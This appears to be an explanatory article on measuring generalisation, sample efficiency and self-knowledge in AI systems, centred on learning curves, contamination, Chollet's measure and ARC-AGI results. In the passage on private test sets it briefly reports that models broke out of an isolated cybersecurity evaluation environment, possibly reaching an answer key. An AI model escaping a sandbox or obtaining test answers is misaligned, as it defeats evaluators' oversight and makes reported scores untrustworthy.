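# Measuring generalisation, sample efficiency and self-knowledge in AI systems

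## What the three measures are and why ordinary test scores miss them

Researchers usually measure an AI system with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and score it by the share of tasks it gets right. The score is useful to someone who wants exactly those tasks done, but much less useful for judging how well the skill extends to other tasks, how much experience the system needed to learn it, or whether the system can tell its sound answers from its guesses.

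Suppose two systems sit the same 100-question chemistry exam and both score 90%. System A trained on several thousand past papers, many with questions nearly identical to the exam's. System B had one short lesson and a page of worked examples. Afterwards, an examiner asks each system how sure it is of each answer. A reports 99% confidence in every answer, including the ten it got wrong. B marks twelve answers as guesses, and those twelve include all ten of its mistakes.

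Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those a system trained on. The exam hardly tests this in A, because A had already seen most of the questions in some form. Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill, measured in examples, words, actions or hours of play. B looks far more sample-efficient than A. Self-knowledge is a system's ability to tell what it knows and can do from what it does not know and cannot do, and only B showed any.

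A system can have one of these properties without the others. B might learn chemistry quickly and still fail at any problem outside the lesson, and a system that can do very little might report its limits accurately. Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that definitions of "artificial general intelligence" based on task performance, a profile of abilities and learning efficiency measure three different quantities, so a system can meet one definition and fail another.

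Psychologists measure self-knowledge by how closely people's reports about their own answers match their actual performance. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies this working definition, which doesn't assume an inner life, to language models. The report can be a stated confidence (whose agreement with accuracy is called calibration), a refusal to answer, or a forecast of success made before the attempt. A close match doesn't prove that a model is drawing on knowledge of itself. The same paper warns that a model can become more reliable simply by lowering its confidence on questions that look difficult, and someone who had never used the model could do the same by reading the questions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a review of this research, leaves open whether models have real self-knowledge or reproduce memorised patterns.

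### How a language model acquires a skill

System B's short lesson sounds like a small amount of experience. Whether it was depends on what came before the lesson.

A language model starts as a network of random numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run a huge body of text through it and adjust the weights so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares the roughly 230 billion words (about 300 billion tokens) used to train one small research model with the perhaps 100 million words a child encounters by age 13. The paper offers this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, since children also see and touch things and talk to people who answer back. Even so, a model trained on that much text is not a beginner when it is given its first chemistry lesson.

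Fine-tuning continues adjusting a model's weights on a smaller set of examples, often for a single task. It often takes hundreds to thousands of examples to generalise well, according to *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025). In-context learning doesn't change the weights. A user puts a few examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern.

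A model can learn different things from the same examples depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of fictional celebrities in each way, then tested whether it could name the celebrity from the description. It was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but almost always failed after fine-tuning on names followed by descriptions. In-context learning also did better overall, though by less, on datasets they built from nonsense words so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. But in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), which used artificial languages with exact grammars, fine-tuning did better on new strings from the language the model had just learned.

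Test-time training makes the examples even harder to count. The system adjusts its weights on the few examples supplied with a test task, answers, and then returns to its original weights for the next task. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied this to grid puzzles that come with two to seven demonstrations each. The program held out one demonstration at a time as a practice question, then flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids to make up to 250 practice items per puzzle. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, one could say that the system learned from three examples or from as many as 250. It had also trained on other, synthetic puzzles beforehand.

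So "how many examples did it need?" has no answer until someone fixes the starting point. The best direct evidence comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models on chess games but withheld the training signal for one skill, responding to check. The models still read the moves that players made in check; they just received no correction on predicting them. When the researchers restored the signal, the models reached the target level with less than 1% of the data that a same-size model needed from scratch. (The figure rises to between 3% and 7.5% if one counts some warm-up steps that contained none of the withheld material.)

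The saving was largely specific to real chess. From the same starting points, models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn a control rule of equal difficulty, made by scrambling the labels of the moves. The further a model had progressed on the rest of its training, the fewer examples of the missing skill it needed. Counting only those examples would make a later version of a model look like a much quicker learner than an earlier one, when the main difference was how much chess each had already been trained on.

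### Degrees of generalisation

Heavy preparation can also look like generalisation. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. He gave the example of a lookup table for a video game, which stores a vast number of game situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it copies the move from the nearest stored one. With enough entries it plays well, but it has learned almost nothing that would help with a different game.

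Chollet sorted systems by how much novelty they can handle:

- **None.** A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation never faces any uncertainty, so it has nothing to generalise to.
- **Local.** After training on many labelled photographs, an image classifier tells cats from dogs in new photographs of the same sort.
- **Broad.** A household robot walks into a kitchen it has never seen and makes coffee. It copes with a wide family of related situations, including some its makers did not foresee.
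- **Extreme.** A system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything it has met. Chollet's examples were humans and possibly other intelligent species.

Most ordinary benchmarks test the local degree of generalisation, because their questions are new but come from the same source as the training questions. Tests of the broad and extreme degrees need out-of-distribution tasks, which differ in kind from the training data. Chollet judged in 2019 that even the most advanced systems fell short of the broad degree. His scale remains more useful than that judgment, which was about systems from seven years ago.

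A task can be new to an AI system without being new to its developers. An engineer could study one type of puzzle from an IQ test, work out the trick and write a program that applies it. Every later puzzle of that type would be new to the program, but the engineer would have done the thinking. Chollet therefore separated system-centric generalisation, where the situation is new to the system, from developer-aware generalisation, where it is also new to the system's developers. Developer-aware generalisation is much harder to test because the developers must not see the tasks in advance.

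To compare systems fairly, Chollet proposes combining generalisation with sample efficiency. Among systems with similar prior knowledge, the best is the one that needs the least experience to reach a fixed level of skill on tasks nobody prepared for. He calls the underlying quantity skill-acquisition efficiency and defines it formally.

### Reading a learning curve

Researchers usually show sample efficiency with a learning curve, which *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines as performance on unseen data plotted against the number of training examples. Ideally, each point is an average over many training sets of the same size, because one unusual set can distort the result.

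There are two obvious ways to turn the curve into a number. A researcher can fix a score and count the examples needed to reach it, or fix the number of examples and record the score. Take two invented systems learning to sort letters by subject:

| Training examples | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 100 | 70% | 60% |
| 300 | 74% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 78% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 93% |

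With a target score of 70%, C needs 100 examples and D needs 300, so C is three times as efficient. With a budget of 1,000 examples, D scores higher, at 80% to C's 78%. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because the curves cross somewhere between 300 and 1,000 examples, and the two methods compare them on opposite sides of the crossing. If one curve had stayed above the other throughout, with both rising, the methods would have agreed. The choice of target also matters, since D reaches 80% before C does.

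Averaging over the whole curve does not settle the comparison between C and D. C averages 72.8% and D 67.6%, but C is ahead only because three of the table's five rows are for small sample sizes. Viering and Loog object that such averages treat every sample size as equally likely and hide the fact that the curves cross.

Learning curves cross often enough to matter when comparing methods. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of two standard methods on 36 datasets. The curves crossed on 15 of them, with the simpler method better on small samples and the more complex one better on large samples. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested a common shortcut for choosing a learning method, which is to train all the candidates on a little data, drop the weaker ones, and repeat with more. The shortcut picked the best candidate less often among methods whose curves frequently crossed. A claim that one system is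 more sample-efficient than another should therefore include the score or the budget at which it holds.

### What else goes into a score

**Contamination** is the presence of test items, or close variants of them, in a system's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes: web crawls pick up benchmark files, blog posts reproduce the problems, fine-tuning collections include similar questions, and some developers add test items on purpose. Filters catch copied wording far better than they catch reworded problems. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. They found at least one reworded equivalent of every problem in one set of programming exercises, and standard filters removed fewer than 1% of those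 equivalents. When they fine-tuned models on reworded items from a reasoning benchmark, at a rate they judged realistic, accuracy on other items of the same benchmark rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. Across their experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, as one would expect from local generalisation. The evidence on this point is weaker, because the model started close to chance on one of the comparison benchmarks.

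**Private test sets** are the standard defence. Organisers keep the items from developers so that systems cannot train on them. This works against direct leaks, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that these are only one of five routes to contamination. A secret medical test may draw on published case reports that the model has read. A question about a future event tests memory if training continued past the event. New items may follow a familiar template, which testers can check for by changing names and numbers and seeing whether the score falls. Finally, a system with tools may find the answers during the test. Isolating it from the internet helps, though in July 2026 models broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation. Accounts differ on whether they obtained an answer key as a result.

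A **human baseline** is how well people do on the same tasks, used as a reference for judging an AI system's score. It depends heavily on who the people are and the conditions they work under. A specialist with an afternoon will set a very different baseline from an online volunteer with two minutes. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and one of those 49 stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them, the testing conditions, and any differences from the AI's version of the test. For sample efficiency, it also matters how much practice the people had.

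**Harnesses** matter most when a system acts over many steps. A harness (or scaffold) is the software that passes observations to a model, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a programming benchmark on which six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another under a shared harness, while switching the harness for one of them moved its score by 9.5 points. This is a single case from a public leaderboard, and the size of the effect varies. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated how closely different harnesses agreed on the ranking of the same models, with results from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another, where higher means closer agreement. The 0.15 estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 0 to 0.58.

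Testers can hold the harness fixed, try each model in several, or treat model and harness together as the system under test. The choice affects sample efficiency because a model whose harness saves notes can use what it learned a hundred moves ago, while the same model without notes may have to learn it again.

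## Grid puzzles that each have a new rule: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet designed his measure of intelligence to give a system no credit for skill that its developers "buy" with prior knowledge or training data. Deep Blue's skill came from prior knowledge that IBM's engineers wrote into it. It beat the world chess champion in 1997 but was no use for anything except similar board games. The skill of OpenAI's system Five came from data. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top players at a version of the video game Dota 2 with 16 characters instead of more than a hundred. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against Five, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Its victories had not revealed this weakness, because a score for skill doesn't show how much prior knowledge or training data was needed to reach it.

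### The formal measure

Chollet's formula divides what a system had to work out for itself by what it was given, then averages the result over many tasks:

> intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

GD, P and E all come from the lengths of computer programs. Call S the shortest program that performs a task well enough to count as success. H(S) is its length, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S with X as its input. The terms are then:

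- Priors (P) are the share of S already present in the system before training, or [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S). Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
- Experience (E) is the share of S that training supplies. Chollet adds it up step by step and counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system. Repeating a lesson costs a fast learner nothing, but a slow learner pays for every repetition it still needs.
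- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of S still missing once one has both the starting system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training, or H(S | training solution, starting system) / H(S).
- Scope is the set of tasks in the average. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success and ω is the value the tester places on reaching it. Chollet accepts that this choice is subjective, and he recommends tasks that matter to humans.

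C is one possible course of training. The formula sums over the courses that end in success, weighting each by its probability, so a system that learns a task only half the time gets roughly half the credit.

Suppose S is 100 bits long. A lightly prepared system starts with 20 of those bits, gets 40 from its examples and has to supply the other 40 itself. Its ratio is 40 / (20 + 40), or about 0.67. A heavily prepared system starts with 90 bits, gets 5 from the examples and supplies 5, for a ratio of 5 / 95, or about 0.05. Both solve the task, but the lightly prepared one earns more than twelve times the credit. (The three parts needn't add up to 100 under the formal definitions. They do here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

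Nobody can calculate this for a real system. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, points out that H is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find the length of the shortest program for every string, or even get within a fixed margin of it. The result also depends on the programming language. In one language, GD might be 1 bit divided by 100, which is close to zero. In another, where every program is a million bits longer, the same task gives 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost one. A tester could remove this dependence by settling on one plain language, but H would still be uncomputable. Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can motivate and inspire Chollet's approach but cannot be its foundation.

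Chollet's definition sets generalisation difficulty to zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples also passes the test. He intended this odd result, as he holds that being ready for an uncertain future takes more than the shortest summary of the past.

### A puzzle solved by hand

Chollet's practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, a set of 1,000 puzzles that he published with the formula. Its design controls the quantities that the formula would have measured. Each puzzle has its own rule, which keeps generalisation difficulty high, and provides only a few demonstrations, which limits experience. Chollet also lists the prior knowledge that the puzzles assume.

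Here is an invented puzzle, smaller than most. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the background.

```
Demonstration 1    Demonstration 2    Demonstration 3    Test
2 2 0 0 0          4 0 0 0 0          1 0 0 0 0          7 0 7 0 7
2 2 0 3 0          0 0 0 6 6          0 0 9 9 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 6 0          0 0 0 0 0          0 5 5 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 8 0 0 0          1 0 0 0 1          0 5 0 0 7

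Output: 2 2        Output: 6 6 6      Output: 9 9 9 9    Output: ?
```

After the first demonstration, a solver might guess that the rule is to copy the top row without its zeros. The second demonstration shows that this is wrong, because copying the row would give a single 4. A better guess is to take the most common colour and repeat it once for each colour in the grid. That fits the first two demonstrations but fails on the third, where 1 is the most common colour and there are only two colours. The rule that fits all three is to find the largest shape and repeat its colour once for each shape. The test grid has four single 7s and one larger shape made of 5s, so the answer is a row of five 5s.

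The solver has to choose the size of the output grid and get every cell right, so a row of four 5s would score nothing, and so would two rows of five. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the current format, in which a solver gets two attempts at each test grid. The original rules allowed three. Puzzles have at least two demonstrations and typically three. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten possible values in each cell.

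Chollet takes the prior knowledge he assumes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know at birth or learn very early. People expect objects to hold together, to persist when hidden and to affect one another by contact, and they expect some objects to pursue goals. They can count and compare small numbers, and they grasp simple geometry such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. Solving the invented puzzle takes an understanding of shapes, sizes and counting, but no language and no facts learned at school.

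Chollet acknowledged that he had no measure of how much generalisation each puzzle required, and that no study had checked whether a good score predicted success at anything else. He also acknowledged that with only 1,000 puzzles, some ideas probably recurred, which might let a system use a shortcut.

### What ARC-AGI-2 changed

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It came from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded to run public contests on the puzzles. The format stayed the same, but the rules became more complex and the designers evened out the spread of difficulty. The evaluation puzzles come in three sets of 120:

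- Anyone can download the public set.
- ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set, but it has passed through the servers of AI companies during tests of their models, so some of it may have leaked.
- The private set decides the contest. Entries run on it without internet access.

ARC-AGI-2 was harder than ARC-AGI-1 for the AI systems of 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* describes two systems that used a language model to write and improve candidate rules for each puzzle. Jeremy Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to figures collected in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). Eric Pang's scored 77.1% and 26.0%. Both tests assume the same prior knowledge, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 evidently depended in part on how simple its rules were.

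The designers report that people can solve all the puzzles. Two people tested the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited members of the public with no special training. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. A puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify, so the reported "100%" reflects how the puzzles were selected and doesn't mean that a typical person would solve them all. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) could therefore describe an AI score of 75% on the public puzzles as well beyond human level.

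### From program search to coding agents

The best scores come from two tests and from different sets of puzzles, so the rows of this table don't form a single series.

| Date | System | Method | Test and set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | Search through combinations of grid operations | ARC-AGI-1, private | about 20% |
| Nov 2024 | The ARChitects | Test-time training | ARC-AGI-1, private | 53.5% |
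| Dec 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Long written reasoning | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC | Generated puzzles and test-time training | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Long written reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 37.6% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Long written reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 95.8% |
| Dec 2026 | Fields Model | Offline, open-source contest entry | ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% |

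**Program search** is the approach Chollet had suggested. An engineer writes a library of small operations, such as "split the grid into shapes", "take the largest" and "count". The system tries combinations until one turns every demonstration input into the right output, then runs that combination on the test grid. The invented puzzle might need four operations. With a library of 100, there are 100 million sequences of four, and most published puzzles are more complicated. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) recounts that systems of this kind led the 2020 contest and that scores then rose only gradually for several years.

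The approach still solves some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a search system with no neural network. It looks for the programs that compress a puzzle best, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles using 30 seconds of processor time on each. They compare this with the top private-set scores of 2025, which favours their system because developers can study the public puzzles. Combined with NVARC's system, theirs reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. If a compact program that fits the demonstrations often solves the test grid, then some of these puzzles may have little generalisation difficulty under Chollet's formula. How much they have depends on what counts as compact, and Case and Danger had built core knowledge into their search.

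**Test-time training** became the dominant approach in 2024. The best ARC-AGI-1 score rose that year from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). The team that scored 55.5% didn't publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. They trained their model on each puzzle's demonstrations before it answered, much as Akyürek and colleagues did in their experiments.

**Reasoning models** write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They can propose a rule, check it against the demonstrations and drop it if it fails, roughly as a person would. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the training set exists to familiarise systems with the format, but it means that o3 had already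 seen puzzles of this kind before it was tested.

Scores then fell on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC, a team of NVIDIA researchers, won the 2025 contest with 24.03%, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. NVIDIA describes the team's entry as a fine-tuned model with 4 billion weights, which is much smaller than commercial systems. The team used the ARChitects' approach and added many synthetic puzzles.

Commercial models were already ahead. In its review of the contest, ARC Prize (2025) credited much of the year's progress to "refinement loops", in which a system drafts a solution, tests it against the demonstrations and uses the errors to write a better one. Berman's system drafted its rules in English and Pang's in Python. A startup called Poetiq built such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

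Within a year, the leading models could score well without Poetiq's help. ARC Prize's *Results*, its table of recorded scores, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. GPT-6 had scored 95.0% in September, a difference of one puzzle in a set of 120. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the leaders, because ten entries in the table have the same score, 98.5%.

### How a top system of 2026 works

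Commercial models can't enter the contest, because entries run without an internet connection and prizewinners must publish their code. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a 2026 target of 85% on the private puzzles within fixed limits on computing power. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed it, based on the results of 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model, won with 91.25%.

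Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry. It scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which the contest bases on the semi-private puzzles. At its centre is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model, running as a set of coding agents:

1. Several agents receive the same puzzle and work on it independently, each in its own workspace.
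2. Each agent writes a program to turn input grids into output grids and tests it.
3. Another component, the refiner, inspects the agents' solutions and revises the candidate answers.

On the invented puzzle, one agent might start with a program that picks the most common colour. The program would fail on the third demonstration, and the agent could then rewrite it. This is still a search for a program, as in 2020, but a language model now proposes the candidates. The model can draw on what it learned about code in training, so it doesn't need to try 100 million combinations.

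Much of the work went into fitting the model onto the contest's hardware. The model's 176 billion weights would fill about 350 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each, but the contest provides four graphics cards with 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some of the model's specialised sub-networks, stored the rest at three bits per weight, and retrained the model to make up for the lost precision. A smaller model speeds up the writing by predicting the next few words in advance. One of the submissions also used weights improved by reinforcement learning, which trains a system on the outcomes of its own attempts. The whole run was limited to twelve hours, an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden puzzles.

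Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The base model probably explains a good deal of it, though. ARC Prize measured 42.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model of the same generation, well above the winning contest score of 2025. The jump from 24% to 91% partly reflects a year of general progress in open models, which contestants could download and build on. That fits ARC Prize's December 2025 forecast that reaching the accuracy target would mainly take engineering. It expected efficiency to need new ideas.

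### What a high score means after years of preparation

Private puzzles stop a system from memorising answers, but it can still become familiar with the kind of puzzle, and there is direct evidence that commercial models have. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, it sent the puzzles as lists of digits, with instructions that didn't mention ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in its reasoning. ARC displays 3 as green and 6 as magenta, and nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. The model had almost certainly seen enough ARC material in training to recognise the format from the digits alone.

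This isn't evidence that Gemini 3 had seen any private puzzle, because the public puzzles and their colour code have been online since 2019. ARC Prize didn't know whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped. It worried that the public and private puzzles may be too alike. If so, a model trained on enough public material can overfit to both, meaning it adapts too closely to them to do as well elsewhere, without anyone leaking an answer.

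In 2019 Chollet advised against any test for which developers could produce new training data at will, and he thought that making puzzles by hand would prevent this. It didn't for long, because a developer can write a generator that combines operations such as "find the largest shape" and "count the shapes" and produces as many puzzles as the budget allows. The generator might never produce the exact rule of a given test puzzle, but a model trained on thousands of similar puzzles would already have learned all the operations it needs and would only have to recognise which ones to combine.

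In terms of the formula, this training moves bits into the priors. The lightly prepared system that had to supply 40 bits of the solution becomes the heavily prepared one that supplies 5. Its score on the puzzle stays the same, because the contest counts solved puzzles and doesn't limit what a system learned beforehand. In test-time training, by contrast, the system learns from the demonstrations that everyone receives. NVARC used both, and we can't tell from its final score alone how much each contributed.

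ARC Prize publishes the cost per puzzle in dollars, but this doesn't fill the gap. It measures the computation a system uses while it answers, which Chollet's formula leaves out. A model could train on a million generated puzzles and then solve new ones for a few cents.

A high score is still evidence of some generalisation, because every private puzzle has a rule that the system hasn't met in that exact form, and a lookup table of old puzzles would fail. ARC Prize holds that reasoning models can adapt to tasks somewhat different from those they know, provided they know the surrounding field well. That puts current systems somewhere between local and broad on Chollet's scale of generalisation. The more thoroughly developers cover the field in advance, the closer a score comes to measuring local generalisation. A correct answer also doesn't establish that the system found the rule the puzzle's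 designer intended.

The puzzles are still useful as a test of sample efficiency. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde considers even ARC-AGI-1 unsaturated for systems that learn from the puzzles alone, without a language model or large amounts of synthetic data. Doing well on the grids didn't at first carry over to other new problems. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The two scores use different scales, since the games also count how many actions a player takes, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6, closed the gap less than two months later.

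## Whether a solved puzzle shows a reusable rule

A system can fill in a test grid correctly while following a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the tester wants to measure. A pupil who has memorised the answer to a sum performs well without being able to add, while one who can add but misreads the numbers performs badly.

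*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which received the colours as digits, got the right answer with a different rule: find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and take the second smallest. On an invented row, 2 5 8, both rules give 5, but on 8 2 5 the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The digits are only labels for colours, so their size is irrelevant to the puzzle.

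Extra test grids don't always expose a rule that won't generalise. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick out the shape at the bottom of a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude instead chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on the demonstrations and on every test grid for that puzzle, but it would fail on a pile where a shape higher up filled a smaller share of its rectangle.

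### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

Both examples come from ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in the ARC format. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023) built it because one correct answer on a counting puzzle doesn't show that a solver can count in other settings. They chose 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and wrote ten puzzles for each, with three test grids per puzzle. They kept the puzzles easy for people.

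Beger and colleagues gave all 480 test grids to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt and had to return the output grid and the rule in words. For comparison, they used unpublished records from the 2023 study, in which online participants saw the puzzles as pictures, drew their answers and wrote their rules.

The team then labelled each rule by hand as intended if it captured the designer's concept, unintended if it fit the demonstrations some other way, or incorrect if it didn't fit them. One person labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed any disagreements. When four people independently judged the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

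The table gives results for models that received the grids as text and could run Python code. The last four columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
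| People (pictures) | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids.

The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of the human rules were unclear or missing. If all of those were unintended rules, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, since 91% of the classifiable human rules were intended. People also wrote about shapes and objects much more often than the models did, and less often about cells, rows and values. But they were looking at pictures, and nobody has tested whether people working from digits would take the same shortcuts as the models.

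The study's figures suggest a practical reason to care whether a model finds the rule the puzzle's designer intended. o3's output grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations. This gap appeared on the next grid after the demonstrations, without any attempt to trip the model up.

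A model's stated rule may not be how it found the answer. In the text condition, the rule matched the model's own grid in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model could have produced the grid first and the explanation afterwards. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, although the overall share of rules in each category was stable.

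Accuracy overstated the models' competence when the puzzles were given as text, but understated it when they were given as pictures. Even with Python, accuracy on pictures fell to 29.2% for o3, 6.9% for Claude and 5.8% for Gemini. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place.

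All three models date from 2025, and Beger and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis of rules on newer ones. They did run a smaller check on GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits in ARC-AGI puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "@". Its two scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On ARC-AGI-2, its scores fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. The grids were otherwise identical, so a solver that reasoned only about shapes and positions should have done equally well. The researchers suspect that GPT-5.2 had adapted to the digit format in training, which would fit the earlier evidence that Gemini 3 had learned ARC's colour code. Strings of unusual symbols may also be harder for a language model to read.

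### Using one rule in five ways

We would expect a person who understands a puzzle's rule to be able to do more with it than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) turns this expectation into a test. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", Marina Mancoridis and colleagues' term for passing a test of a concept while failing related questions that anyone who understood the concept could answer.

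A model sees a puzzle's demonstrations and then does one of five tasks. The invented puzzle from the previous section, where the rule was to find the largest shape and repeat its colour once for each shape, can illustrate them:

- **Definition:** write a program that carries out the rule. The testers run it on about 300 grids.
- **Classification:** decide whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule. A grid with five shapes and an output of only four cells doesn't. The model must judge all five pairs correctly.
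- **Constrained generation:** invent a new input and its output.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- **Inversion:** work backwards from an output. For a row of five 5s, any grid with five shapes would do, as long as the largest has colour 5.

Programs check the answers, so the scoring doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a rule stated in words. The researchers used the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and gave a model credit for a puzzle only if it passed all five tasks.

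| Model | Ordinary grid score | All five tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 37.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 52.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 24.8 |

Much of the drop of 25 to 52 points arises because the chances of failing each task compound across five tasks. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time. Every model did better than its separate task scores would predict if the results were independent, probably because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in every format.

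The researchers made a fairer comparison on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. Retrying each of the five tasks once exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for retrying a single task five times. The variety of tasks therefore added about five percentage points (with a plausible range of 1 to 10.5), and most of these failures look like ordinary unreliability.

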